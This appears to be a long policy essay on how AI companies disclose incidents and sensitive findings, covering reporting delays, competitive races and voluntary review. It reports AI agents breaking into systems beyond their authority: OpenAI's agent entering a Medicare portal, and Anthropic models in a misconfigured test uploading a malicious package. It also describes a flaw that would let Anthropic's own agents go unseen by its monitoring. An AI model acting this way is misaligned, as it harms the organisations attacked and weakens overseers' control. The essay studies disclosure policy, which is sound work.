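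OpenAI sent the email to an address where members of the public can report security flaws, and nobody at the agency noticed it for nearly 36 hours. OpenAI wrote that a model had "identified a way to make the server carry out instructions". It also disclosed that the model had read internal files and created a small test file on the server, and said it had found no sign of access to patient records. But the subject of the email was a "security vulnerability", which made it read like a tip from an outside researcher.

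The email resembled coordinated disclosure, which assumes that the person reporting a flaw has not used it to take anything, but here the reporter was responsible for the intruder. Services Australia needed to know immediately that someone had been inside its system, so that it could look for other damage. It could learn about the flaw afterwards. A phone call to the agency's security chief would have been more appropriate than a message to a shared inbox.

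According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*, Services Australia then confirmed the flaw on 15 September and told the national cybersecurity centre the same day. The prime minister's office and several bodies responsible for cybersecurity and AI safety heard nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach in New York on 23 September, eight days after Services Australia confirmed the flaw. The released messages show that government staff had worried in the meantime that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready.

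The agency needed some of those 13 days to confirm the flaw and protect the portal. The delay also gave officials time to prepare for an embarrassing announcement. The breach had gone undetected for almost three months, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's own investigation would examine why. An authority that reads an incident report first can have a reputation to protect too, particularly when it is also the victim.

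None of the state laws would have required OpenAI to report this incident. If it had qualified, the 15-day limit would have expired by 27 August and the 72-hour limit by 15 August, both well before the email. A short deadline would have removed most of the delay after OpenAI found the breach, but it would not have shortened the 54 days before 12 August, during which the break-in went unnoticed in OpenAI's records.

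### What the other disclosures reveal about timing

Fortune reported that by 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. A case from the end of June published in mid-October would have come out three and a half months after it happened. The company published the cases in batches, including six in the week before the Medicare announcement. Publishing in batches is reasonable if a search through old records turns up many incidents at once, but each victim has an interest in hearing about its own case as soon as the company understands it.

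Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July and a fourth by 9 September. In all four, the company had told Claude models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet, and they broke into real systems. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt to hide what they had done.

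The table leaves a cell blank where no date is established. OpenAI's 19 cases may include some of the incidents in the other rows.

| Incident | Event | Notice to those affected | Notice to government | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, German website | May | | | By Reuters, after the Hugging Face disclosure |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 19 June | 10 September | 10 September, to the agency; about 19 September, to the prime minister's office | 23 September, by the prime minister |
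| OpenAI, Hugging Face | June to July | Hugging Face detected it first | OpenAI reports contact with authorities, without a date | 16 July, by Hugging Face; 21 July, by OpenAI |
| OpenAI, 19 cases together | Mostly May or June | | | By 16 October |
| Anthropic, first three | | | | 30 July |
| Anthropic, fourth | | | | By 9 September |

In the first three rows, someone other than OpenAI told the public first. Hugging Face had itself noticed the attack, a news agency found that agents had hijacked a website in the German case, and Albanese announced the Medicare breach after OpenAI had informed the affected agency. OpenAI deserves some credit for reporting the Medicare breach, because nobody in Australia had noticed it and the company could have kept quiet.

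The Medicare row also lacks an important column, the date of discovery. Without it, nobody can tell whether a company was slow to notice an incident or slow to admit it, and the remedies differ. Australians know that OpenAI was slow to do both because parliament obtained the correspondence. The state forms list the date of the incident but not the date of discovery. A law could require the date of discovery in every incident report and every later public account.

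### How air-accident investigators handle comments

After an accident, airlines and aircraft makers have much the same interests as an AI company would. They know the most about what went wrong and may have the most to lose from an honest report, so international civil aviation rules assign the report to someone else.

The country where the crash happened normally leads the investigation. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international aviation, then sets out a procedure for the draft:

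1. The investigators send it to the other countries involved, including those of the airline and the manufacturer, which can obtain the companies' comments.
2. Those countries have 60 days to reply, unless they agree on an extension.
3. The investigators either change the draft to reflect a comment or, if the country that made it wishes, attach the comment to the final report.
4. They publish, if possible within 12 months of the accident. If they need longer, they issue an interim statement on each anniversary.

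The draft stays confidential for a limited time, and nobody may circulate it without the investigators' permission. The airline is consulted, which means a short delay for the public, but it cannot veto the report or remove a passage for being unflattering.

Disagreements over a draft report can become public. After an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX crashed in 2019, killing 157 people, American investigators thought the Ethiopian draft paid too little attention to the crew's performance. The final report, in December 2022, left out their latest comments, so the American agency published them on its own website a few days later. Readers could then compare the two views, although the procedure had not worked as intended.

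Under this arrangement, Australian investigators would have written the account of the Medicare breach, and OpenAI would have had the right to correct errors and have its objections printed. In the Hugging Face investigation, by contrast, OpenAI set the limits of the inquiry, and outsiders wrote what they could within them. Independent authorship is probably the most valuable feature of air-accident investigation to copy, because a fixed comment period helps little if the company also decides what the investigators can examine.

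Other features would need to change. A year is too long to wait for a report when the company may have replaced the model several times by then. An AI investigator would do better to publish a brief factual account within a month, like aviation's 30-day preliminary report, and the analysis later. A more fundamental difference is that a crash is hard to hide. Investigators do not depend on the airline to learn that an aircraft is missing, but OpenAI was apparently the only party that knew its agent had entered the Medicare portal. An AI accident investigator could therefore do nothing without rules that require companies to report incidents and preserve their logs.

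### The securities rule and its capped delay

Since December 2023, companies that sell securities to the US public have had to disclose serious cyber incidents to investors. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) gives them four business days after they determine that an incident is material, meaning a reasonable investor would consider it important. They must decide whether it is material without unreasonable delay. The disclosure must describe the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its likely effect on the company, but it can leave out technical details that would hinder the response.

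A company may delay this announcement only if the US Attorney General determines that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety and tells the SEC so in writing. The first delay lasts up to 30 days, and the Attorney General can extend it by up to 30 more. In extraordinary circumstances involving national security, a final extension of up to 60 days is possible. Any delay beyond these 120 days requires a special order from the SEC.

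AT&T used this procedure in 2024. It learned in April that someone had stolen records of calls and texts by nearly all its mobile customers. The Justice Department approved a delay on 9 May and another on 5 June, and AT&T announced the theft on 12 July. The announcement gave the dates of both approvals, so the public could later see who had approved the delay and how long it had lasted.

An AI rule could copy three parts of this design almost unchanged. An official outside the company decides whether to delay disclosure, for a reason defined by law. The delay ends on a known date unless the official extends it. The public learns of the incident before the technical details, which suits an attack whose method criminals could still use.

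The rule's trigger would carry over less well. It covers intrusions into the reporting company's own systems, so it would apply to victims such as Hugging Face but not to a company whose model attacked somebody else. Materiality to investors is also the wrong test, because a break-in at a foreign statistics portal may matter to the country concerned without affecting the AI company's value. A better trigger would be any unauthorised access by a developer's model to someone else's system, whether or not it happened in a test.

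A four-business-day cap starting on 12 August would have expired on 18 August, more than five weeks before Australians learned of the Medicare breach. But if every extension had been granted, the announcement could have waited until mid-December, later than it actually came. The cap's advantage is that an official would have had to justify the delay three times, whereas OpenAI and the Australian government each decided privately how long to take.

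### Whether publicity makes companies less candid

The usual argument for keeping reports confidential is that people are more truthful when what they say won't appear in the news. The events of 2026 give this some support. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack, California's attorney general opened an investigation and members of Congress demanded records. Australia's taskforce is considering whether the Medicare breach was a crime. Developers that disclosed nothing attracted much less attention, though KQED points out that they may have had incidents too. A company's lawyers could reasonably conclude that the company is better off searching less thoroughly for incidents.

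California's legislature also justified exempting incident reports from public-records law by finding that they could contain information that would threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a good reason to withhold an unpatched flaw for a few weeks, but it hardly justifies keeping the whole report, including the company's name and the date, from the public indefinitely.

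Aviation also keeps some safety information confidential. Pilots and controllers can report near misses and mistakes to a system run by NASA, which removes identifying details before it publishes anything. NASA cannot punish anyone, which makes it easier to trust. Regulators generally waive penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. After a crash, investigators protect cockpit recordings and witness statements, but the final report identifies the airline and explains what went wrong.

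Something similar could work for AI. An engineer's interview or a report of an agent misbehaving harmlessly inside a company could stay confidential, while a break-in at someone else's organisation would lead to a public report with names. The state laws are more protective than this, since they apply the same confidentiality to near misses and catastrophes. Anonymity is also less useful here than for pilots, because only a few companies train models large enough for the laws to cover. A summary detailed enough to teach other developers something would often reveal which company it was about. Illinois sends its reports directly to the attorney general, the state's chief law officer, which may discourage candour more than publication would.

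There is also evidence that publicity can encourage disclosure. Anthropic published its first three incidents soon after OpenAI's announcement, and Meta later disclosed some of its own. Once one company admits to a problem that others probably share, staying silent becomes riskier for them, because a victim, journalist or employee may reveal the incident first. A confidential report to a state office would not have put this pressure on competitors.

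This depends on somebody going first, and the German case shows that even a company that discloses a great deal may leave things out. In a letter of 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation and 19 other organisations told Senate leaders that AI companies had "not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents". They argued that companies decide how much to disclose when transparency is voluntary, and asked for binding federal standards and mandatory independent audits.

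The penalties for failing to report an incident are small at present. A fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company large enough to face it, and the state can impose it only if it finds out about the incident. If a company thinks there is a one in ten chance of that, the expected fine is $100,000, which is probably less than the legal cost of a single investigation. Making reports more confidential would reduce the downsides of reporting somewhat. Letting inspectors search a company's logs for unreported incidents would do more to encourage reporting, because companies that hid incidents would be more likely to be caught.

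## How competition shortens the time a company will wait

A company usually gains by staying quiet about an accident for longer, but holding back a discovery becomes riskier each day because a competitor may publish first. A reviewer who can only ask for a delay therefore depends on the company believing that the risk is acceptable.

### An illustrative model

The model here is illustrative, and its dollar figures are made up. Suppose a company has a finding ready to publish and a reviewer asks it to wait T days. Rivals are working on the same problem, and they publish it at a constant rate of r per day. The chance that nobody publishes during the wait is e^(−rT), where e is about 2.718, so the company loses priority with probability 1 − e^(−rT). If priority is worth V to the company and waiting is worth B, it waits only if

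(1 − e^(−rT)) × V < B.

B covers what the company itself gains by waiting, such as goodwill from officials, fewer lawsuits and time to protect its own systems. Benefits to others count toward B only if the company cares about them or would have to pay for the harm caused by not waiting.

Let V be $100 million and B be $10 million. For a large AI company, $100 million is a reasonable value for a famous result. Murgia's *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?* describes OpenAI and Anthropic as racing to list their shares at valuations above $1 trillion, and $100 million is a ten-thousandth of $1 trillion.

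If one rival is about 60 days behind on average, r is 1/60. A 30-day wait then carries a 39% chance of losing priority, which costs the company $39 million on average, almost four times what it gains by waiting. The longest wait it will accept is −ln(1 − B/V)/r, or 6.3 days. Three such rivals triple the rate and cut the limit to 2.1 days. They also make the delay less useful to defenders, because the result stops being secret when anyone publishes it. A planned 30-day delay would last about 24 days on average with one rival and 16 with three.

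The model's result depends heavily on the constant rate. A company that knew its rival was exactly 60 days behind could wait 59 days and still publish first. In the model, the rival might publish tomorrow, which is closer to the situation of companies that see little of each other's work.

The model also assumes that the company gets the whole $10 million benefit however short the wait, which favors waiting. If the benefit instead built up evenly over 30 days, the first day of waiting would bring in about $0.3 million but add about $1.7 million in risk, so the company would not wait at all.

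### Equal waits and certified dates

Suppose the company and all its rivals agree to publish each finding 30 days after registering it. If the company registers a finding on 1 March, it publishes on 31 March, and a rival that registers the same finding on 10 March publishes on 9 April. The order stays the same, so the company loses no priority by waiting and can accept any delay whose other costs are below $10 million. But if one of the three rivals stays outside the agreement, r is 1/60 again and the limit returns to 6.3 days.

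Companies could also establish priority before publishing, as Szilard wanted physicists to do with journals' dates of receipt. A company could deposit a salted hash of its paper with a trusted office, which would record the date. This would protect scientific credit better than it would protect headlines or sales, which tend to go to whoever announces first. If it protected half the value of priority, the company would have $50 million at risk and would wait up to 13.4 days if it had one rival.

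| Loss if a rival publishes first | Longest wait, one rival | Longest wait, three rivals |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 6.3 days | 2.1 days |
| $50 million | 13.4 days | 4.5 days |
| $20 million | 42 days | 14 days |
| $10 million or less | No limit | No limit |

A dated hash proves that the company had a text by that date but not that the text was correct, so a company could deposit dozens of speculative drafts and later reveal only the one that turned out to be right. The office could guard against this by asking for a computer-checked proof or, for an attack on a cipher, by asking the company to decrypt a test message. It would also have to keep the deposit's existence secret, because r rises when rivals hear that a result exists.

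### What a rumour did to the rate

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives an unusually precise account of this effect. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow could break down, with speeds growing without limit. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, which include this question. It set its agents to work on all the problems still open. On 5 September, 88 hours after the first agent started, they had a proof that a smooth flow can break down. Checking the proof by computer took another 17 hours.

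The rumour was wrong. It concerned Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, who had solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity. OpenAI learned this only when it contacted them to offer a joint announcement. The rumour helped lead to a real proof, but OpenAI also had a new model whose mathematical ability was improving quickly, so it might have tried the problem soon anyway.

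If a rival needed 105 hours on average after hearing a rumour, the longest acceptable wait in the model would be 11 hours. One case is weak evidence for a rate, but even a rival that took ten times as long would reduce the limit to less than five days.

The rumour also led Buckmaster and Alpöge, whom it was about, to release their work sooner. They had a computer-checked proof by 22 August and wanted weeks to make it readable. They released it in early September with an apology for the writing, which Buckmaster blamed on outside pressure. OpenAI announced its own result 12 hours later, according to Quanta Magazine.

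The same thing happened on a larger scale in October, when OpenAI released 722 mathematical papers at once. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* describes mathematicians rushing out their own AI-assisted work that week because they had heard the release was coming. A committee of mathematicians that OpenAI had helped set up had just published guidelines for such releases. OpenAI says it drew on them, but it rejected the request to stop testing proprietary models on advanced problems. A company loses little by presenting its results better, but stopping would have left the problems to Anthropic.

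### Two proofs in one day

On 23 November 2026 both companies released proofs that VP ≠ VNP. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains the question through two formulas for combining the numbers in a square table, the determinant and the permanent. Both add up the same products, but the determinant gives half of them a minus sign. Computers can calculate the determinant quickly, but in the 1970s Leslie Valiant conjectured that no method using only additions and multiplications could calculate the permanent quickly.

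Anthropic proved that, for a table with n rows, the number of steps grows at least as fast as 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) for some constant c > 0, which eventually exceeds any fixed power of n. Aaronson reports that OpenAI's proof has 5/4 in place of 4/3, so its bound is slightly weaker. RBC-Ukraine's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків* puts the gap between the two releases at about six hours.

By waiting a day, Anthropic would have lost its place as the first to publish if OpenAI was going to publish that evening anyway, but it might have lost nothing if OpenAI published only because Anthropic had. Anthropic could hardly have known which was true, and a company in that position has good reason to assume that its competitor will publish anyway.

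Neither company had much reason to wait, because no cipher depends on the result. They also no longer needed to wait for referees. Lean, a program that checks proofs, had verified Anthropic's proof, and the company published it before any mathematician had reviewed it. Checking a proof used to take months, and that unavoidable delay gave everyone time to think about the proof's consequences.

The same two companies acted very differently when they found weaknesses in deployed encryption. Neither has published its method, though each could have claimed a spectacular first. In the model's terms, B was probably larger than V. Publishing could have endangered their own systems and customers, and would have angered a government that can restrict their exports. They also announced the findings together and withheld the exact dates of discovery, which leaves little credit to race for.

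### The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

In July 2025 the organisers of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, tried to get AI companies to wait the same length of time before announcing their results. El País' *Cómo los gigantes de la IA intentaron tomar al asalto* (2026) reconstructs the dispute from interviews with a dozen people. The organisers had invited six companies, including Google and OpenAI, to the event in Australia. The volunteers who mark the students' answers refused to mark the companies' for free. They also asked that any AI results stay private until at least a week after the closing ceremony, so that the news would be about the students.

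Gregor Dolinar, the president of the Olympiad's board, told El País that the organisers passed this request to the invited companies and that all of them agreed. The newspaper adds that OpenAI did not reply. Reuters' *Google, OpenAI's AI models claim gold at global math competition* (2025) gives the agreed date as 28 July. OpenAI announced a gold-medal score on Saturday 19 July, shortly after the ceremony. On Monday the organisers released the other companies from the agreement, and Google published its own score a week before the agreed date.

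OpenAI researcher Noam Brown gave a different account. He said a board member had asked the company to wait until after the ceremony, which it did. "At no point did anyone request that we announce later than that," he wrote, as quoted by Willison in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes a critic, Mikhail Samin, who said the cooperating companies had agreed on the later date at a meeting on 16 July. OpenAI had not asked the Olympiad to mark its answers, and it had declined an earlier invitation to a version of the contest that used formal, computer-checkable proofs.

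These accounts are mostly compatible. OpenAI may have missed the meeting because it was not cooperating, and then heard from only one board member. Brown and El País disagree about whether OpenAI ever received the later date, and nobody has published a message that would settle it.

Whoever is right, the agreement lasted two days after one company published. Only the organisers could certify a score officially, and they offered this to companies that cooperated, but it did not attract OpenAI, which had three former medallists mark its answers instead. Google kept its word and had its score certified, but OpenAI got most of the attention. The result was harmless to publish, so the companies had less reason to wait than they would with an attack on a cipher. Still, a misunderstanding can break an agreement of this kind as easily as bad faith can.

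### The unilateralist's curse

Secrets held by several companies tend to come out because of misjudgment as well as competition. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) considers a group whose members care only about the common good, and any of whom can take some step alone. Each member judges separately whether the step would do more good than harm, and some will judge wrongly. Since it takes only one member to act, the most optimistic one decides for everyone, and the group acts more often than it should.

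Suppose five companies hold a finding that none of them should publish, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to publish. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance that at least one publishes is 41%. With two companies, it would be 19%.

This calculation assumes that the companies make their mistakes independently. If all five followed the same adviser, they would be right or wrong together and the risk would be 10%. The real risk is probably between the two figures, since companies read the same papers and hire from the same small group of experts but do not share their deliberations.

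*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), the journal version, proposes that people in this position should be reluctant to act alone. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* objects that sensible people already allow for their own fallibility. If only one of five companies is willing to publish, it should consider that the other four may have noticed a reason to wait. This helps only if the company knows that the others have the finding and have chosen to wait, because a company that believes it alone has the finding can't learn anything from their silence.

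*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects more broadly that people who ignored the consensus are responsible for a good deal of progress. It points out that Bostrom and his colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle. This is a strong argument against making conformity a general rule for science. It has less force when the result is a working attack on a widely used cipher, because publication cannot be undone, while a paper held back for some months can still be published.

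The same arithmetic is a reason not to give many reviewers a veto. If five agencies each had a veto and each independently blocked 10% of harmless papers, together they would block 41% of them.

### Shorter gaps between models

R&D World (2026) cites a tracker that put the median gap between a leading laboratory's major releases at 49 days in early 2026, compared with about 170 in 2023. The government's voluntary review of a model can take up to 30 days. If a rival releases a model every 49 days, a 30-day review that starts at a random time has about a 61% chance of overlapping with a release. At one release every 170 days, the chance would be about 18%. Real releases are less regular, and a rival's new model may not match the one under review, but it can easily take attention and some customers away from it.

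Simon Mattias Koser, a co-founder of the AI start-up Tzafon, told R&D World that the fast pace is exactly why voluntary reviews are necessary. He is right that the public has more to lose when models improve faster, but the company also loses more for each day it spends on review.

### How much a race really costs the loser

The best measurements of the effects of losing priority come from biology. The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein used a public database that records when each team deposits its results to study teams working out the structures of the same proteins. In *Scooped!*, they found that the teams that came second were 2.5% less likely to publish at all and 18% less likely to get into a leading journal, and that they received about 20% fewer citations. These losses are far from total, and scientists they surveyed expected them to be larger.

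If an AI company also lost only a fifth of the value, it would have $20 million at stake and could wait 42 days with one rival. But executives act on the loss they fear, and they may overestimate it, as the biologists did. Journalists and investors may also care more than biologists about who was first, and few people outside mathematics will remember that there were two proofs of VP ≠ VNP.

*Race to the Bottom*, a companion paper by Hill and Stein, found that the proteins that looked most important attracted the most competition, and that teams finished those structures faster but at lower quality. The pattern was weaker among research groups whose jobs depended less on publishing first. If AI companies behave similarly, they will be least willing to delay publishing the findings that most need careful review.

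### Promises without penalties

Companies could try to solve the problem by promising each other to wait. The chemical industry tried something similar after a gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people in 1984. The main American trade association required its members to follow a safety and environmental code called Responsible Care, but did not effectively punish those that fell short. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox measured the results from the toxic emissions that factories report to the government. Dirtier companies were more likely to take part, and members then reduced their emissions more slowly than non-members.

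The likely explanation is that membership improved a company's reputation whether or not it changed anything in its factories. Members differed from other companies from the start, so the comparison cannot show what they would have done without the code, but the results are hard to read as a success.

American nuclear power companies did much better. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, they set up an institute that inspects every plant and shows the ratings to the industry's chief executives. Poor ratings could raise a plant's insurance costs, and a government regulator that could close plants backed the institute. The companies also knew that another accident anywhere could shut all of them down. But most of them sold electricity in separate regions, so a company that spent a month fixing a reactor seldom lost customers to the others. AI companies also fear a disaster that would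 hurt them all, but they compete for the same customers.

AI companies have already found it hard to keep promises that their competitors have not made. Murgia reports that Anthropic weakened its pledge to halt or withhold models it could not make safe, citing competition and its lack of faith in one-sided pledges. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI development to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him, but Anthropic and OpenAI both insisted that they would keep training new models. The White House Accord that six companies signed later that month has no stated penalty for breaking it.

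### Why rivalry also keeps things secret

Competition pushes companies to announce successes sooner, but it also gives them reasons to hide how they achieved those successes. When Reuters asked Brown how much computing power the Olympiad result had taken, he would say only that it was "very expensive". A company that announces a result without the method gets most of the credit and keeps its technical lead. Its rivals learn that the problem can be solved, but outside experts get little they can check.

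Companies have even less reason to publish failures. Terence Tao, a mathematician and former Olympiad medallist, pointed out in 2025 that a team could try the problems, do badly and withdraw without anyone knowing it had taken part. He declined to comment on results whose testing methods the companies had not disclosed beforehand. In 2005, medical journals addressed a similar problem by refusing to publish clinical trials that researchers had not registered in advance. OpenAI did better in October 2026, when it reported that it had given its model about 4,000 problems in total, which let readers see that most attempts had produced nothing worth releasing.

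The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each gave a reason in 1981 to expect that companies cannot hide bad news for long. Suppose ten companies run the same safety test and get ten different scores, from 1 to 10. If all of them stay silent, customers assume each has the average score of 5.5, so every company with a 6 or more gains by publishing. Customers then know that the silent companies average 3, so those with a 4 or 5 publish too. The company with a 3 follows, then the one with a 2, until only the worst is silent and customers can infer its score.

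The argument works only if outsiders know there is a result to disclose. Suppose one company in ten has had a break-in that nobody else has noticed, and admitting it would cost the company $100 million in lost business. Customers who know the odds, but not which company it was, treat each silent company as 10% likely to have had a break-in and cut its business by $10 million. The company with the break-in saves $90 million by saying nothing. The other nine lose $10 million each and cannot easily prove that nothing happened. Ronald Dye, an accounting researcher, worked out this exception in 1985.

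People can also fail to draw the obvious conclusion when they know that something is missing. Film studios sometimes withhold a film from critics until it opens, usually because it is bad. Alexander Brown, Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo found in 2012 that such films earned 10% to 30% more in the US than comparable films that critics had reviewed in advance. If film audiences do not treat a missing review as a bad one, AI customers will probably not treat a missing safety report that way either.

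### Developers outside any agreement

The NSA reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research. Even if both complied, neither could be sure that a developer in China would pause too. HotNews.ro's *Două modele AI au obținut 100% la cel mai prestigios concurs* (2026) reports that two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, were the first to announce results from the 2026 Olympiad, both with perfect scores. A year earlier, a gold-medal score with one problem unsolved had been world news. An American investor who tried the 2026 problems on other models found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, also solved all of them.

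An agreement among the leading companies can still let them wait longer if the outsiders are well behind. In the model, the companies can wait 19 days when a single outside rival is 180 days away on average, three times as long as when it is 60 days away. The value of the agreement therefore depends on how quickly outsiders catch up, which its members have to keep checking.

Open-weight models are harder to account for, because nobody knows who is using them or for what. Suppose 1,000 groups download a capable model and search independently for the same attack, and each would need 50 years on average to find it. The first success would come after about 18 days on average. If they all meant to publish, the company that found the attack first would wait less than two days. No agency could ask all 1,000 to hold back, since it would not know who they were.

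Many of the people searching for an attack on a cipher would never publish it. A foreign intelligence service that found the same attack as the company would use it secretly, so the company would not lose credit for the discovery or learn that someone else had made it. The company might then wait far longer than the model suggests, while the users it meant to protect were already exposed.

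## When voluntary consultation is enough

In a voluntary consultation, the author makes the final decision about publication. Consultation therefore works only if the reviewer can give good advice and authors have their own reasons to follow it. The cases from physics, cryptography, virology and AI suggest seven conditions for success, four of which seem necessary.

### Four necessary conditions

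Voluntary consultation works only if few parties can hold the finding and the reviewer can reach all of them, because any holder who never hears the request can publish. In 1982 the NSA could have written to every academic cryptographer in the country, since there were only a few dozen. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, puts the number of people relevant to advancing frontier AI at roughly tens of thousands. Scher also cites an estimate that developers worked out about half of the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide. No authority could reliably find every group with that much equipment. The number of holders varies by finding, from perhaps two for a cipher attack that requires an unreleased model and a huge amount of computing to perhaps hundreds for a clever training trick.

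The reviewer also has to understand the finding. The American biosecurity board asked for cuts to the bird flu papers but changed its mind three months later, partly because it had learned more about the ferret experiments. For ciphers, VandeHei considers the NSA the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test the best models and handle an encryption emergency, but the agency's codebreakers may prefer to keep some flaws secret.

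A reviewer's competence can also depend on access to the company's systems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes a flaw that METR found while working inside Anthropic. Changing one setting made the company's software misclassify the activity of its own AI agents, so its monitoring would probably miss them. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems. A reviewer who received only a draft report would not have known to ask about it.

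Waiting only postpones the harm unless someone can use the delay. In December 2026 defenders could use almost any extra month, because a replacement for the weakened ciphers already existed. WSOC-TV's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems* reports that about 70% of British internet traffic had post-quantum protection and Cloudflare had moved its own deadline from 2029 to 2027. The NSA was in a much worse position in 1982. According to Wallerstein, it was designing codes and equipment to last through 2030, and no author would have waited for it to replace them.

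Finally, the author has to gain from waiting, or at least not lose much. Cryptographers in the 1980s gained little from the NSA's review, but they lost almost nothing because the journals reviewed their papers at the same time. OpenAI and Anthropic had more to gain in 2026, since their own systems relied on the weakened ciphers. A company has no such reason to wait if its result is harmless but famous and it has a close rival.

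### Three conditions that help

Consultation is easier when sensitive results are rare. The NSA raised concerns about roughly 4% of the papers it saw. At that rate, 31 of the 722 mathematical papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 would have needed attention. Two researchers needed nearly a month to check Anthropic's AES attack, and at that pace one person would need about five years to check all 31. The true number of sensitive papers was surely much smaller, because most mathematics has nothing to do with ciphers, but someone would still have had to look through all 722 to identify them. Consultation can also work when sensitive results are common, as it did from 1940, when physicists held back a large part of a whole subject.

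Researchers lose less by delaying publication when their claim to have found a result first is protected. This protection matters most when a rival is close to the same result. As far as anyone has reported, Anthropic knew of no competitor about to publish the attack on HAWK, so it could wait without a certificate of priority.

An end date makes a request easier to accept and lets defenders plan. It is not necessary for cooperation, since authors waited without one in both 1940 and 2026. It matters more to the public, because without a date a short delay can become permanent secrecy that nobody decided on.

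### The cases compared

The entries in this table are rough judgements. "Useful delay" means that the wait gave someone time to do something worthwhile, and "no loss" means that waiting did the author little harm.

| Case | Few holders | Competent reviewer | Rare | Useful delay | No loss | Priority safe | End date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear physics, 1939 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No | No | No | The Paris group published within weeks |
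| Nuclear physics, 1940–42 | Mostly | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Authors held papers back, some until after the war |
| NSA scheme, from 1981 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Seldom | Yes | Yes | No | Of about 200 papers, authors changed six and withdrew three |
| Bird flu, 2011–12 | Partly | Partly | Yes | Little | Unclear | Partly | No | Both papers came out in full, four to six months after the request for cuts |
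| AI Olympiad scores, 2025 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the students | No | No | Yes | OpenAI announced nine days before the date others had accepted |
| HAWK attack, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes | Anthropic published in July, after giving notice in June |
| Lattice papers, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Anthropic published in full two weeks after sending out drafts, following several days of rumours |
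| Withheld cipher weaknesses, 2026 | Apparently | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | No | The methods were still secret in early December, but outsiders had guessed a target |
| Medicare breach, 2026 | Yes | None involved | No | No | Yes | Not relevant | No | OpenAI told the agency after 83 days |

In the two cases where authors did not wait, in 1939 and 2025, they stood to lose priority. HAWK met every condition and went smoothly. Some of the other rows fit less well.

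The physicists of 1940 kept quiet for years, even though they had no end date and no software patch to wait for. The delay still served to stay ahead of Germany, but the war probably did more to keep them quiet than any feature of the journals' procedure. The table has no peacetime example of competitors who kept a prized result secret for years. The withheld cipher weaknesses could become one, but they had been secret for only months.

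The NSA's scheme succeeded only in that authors cooperated, since nobody could show that it had protected a secret. The lattice papers met all four necessary conditions, and the outside panel produced a useful estimate of the danger, but people still panicked, so a review can work well for authors and defenders while leaving everyone else badly informed.

The Medicare case is different because OpenAI was too willing to wait. The conditions predict whether an author will hold a text back, and a company that has had an embarrassing accident already has a reason to do so.

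The table also has a bias that more research could not easily remove. It would not include a consultation that kept a finding completely secret, or one in which an agency talked a company out of publishing something harmless.

### Flaws, capabilities and accidents

A security flaw with a known fix usually meets the conditions for voluntary consultation. One researcher or a small team has found it, the vendor understands its own product, and a patch takes weeks or months. The researcher can still get credit in the public notice. AI weakens this arrangement mainly by making flaws common, which is why Anthropic had thousands of reports waiting for patches in November 2026.

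General capability results meet the conditions for a delay less often. Suppose a company finds that its new model can plan most of a difficult biology experiment without help. Several competitors are probably close to the same result, and no patch exists. Hospitals, laboratories and governments can prepare only if they know about the result. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological dangers, argues that publishing such results gives outsiders time to put safeguards in place and develop defensive technologies. A delay would therefore leave the public less time to prepare.

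Fist, Khan and colleagues argue in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that most leading companies in both the US and China probably already know the general technical measures of AI progress, so publishing them would do little to change who is ahead. They make an exception for specific breakthroughs that foreign competitors lack, and they want companies to share general capability information voluntarily.

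The company can also publish the evidence for a capability without the means to reproduce it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) compares this to drug companies, which publish trial protocols and side effects but not how to manufacture the drug. Under its proposed scale of disclosure, a laboratory could give sensitive material such as model weights or prompts only to vetted researchers who want to repeat the work. A reviewer of a capability result would then need to advise on only a few details.

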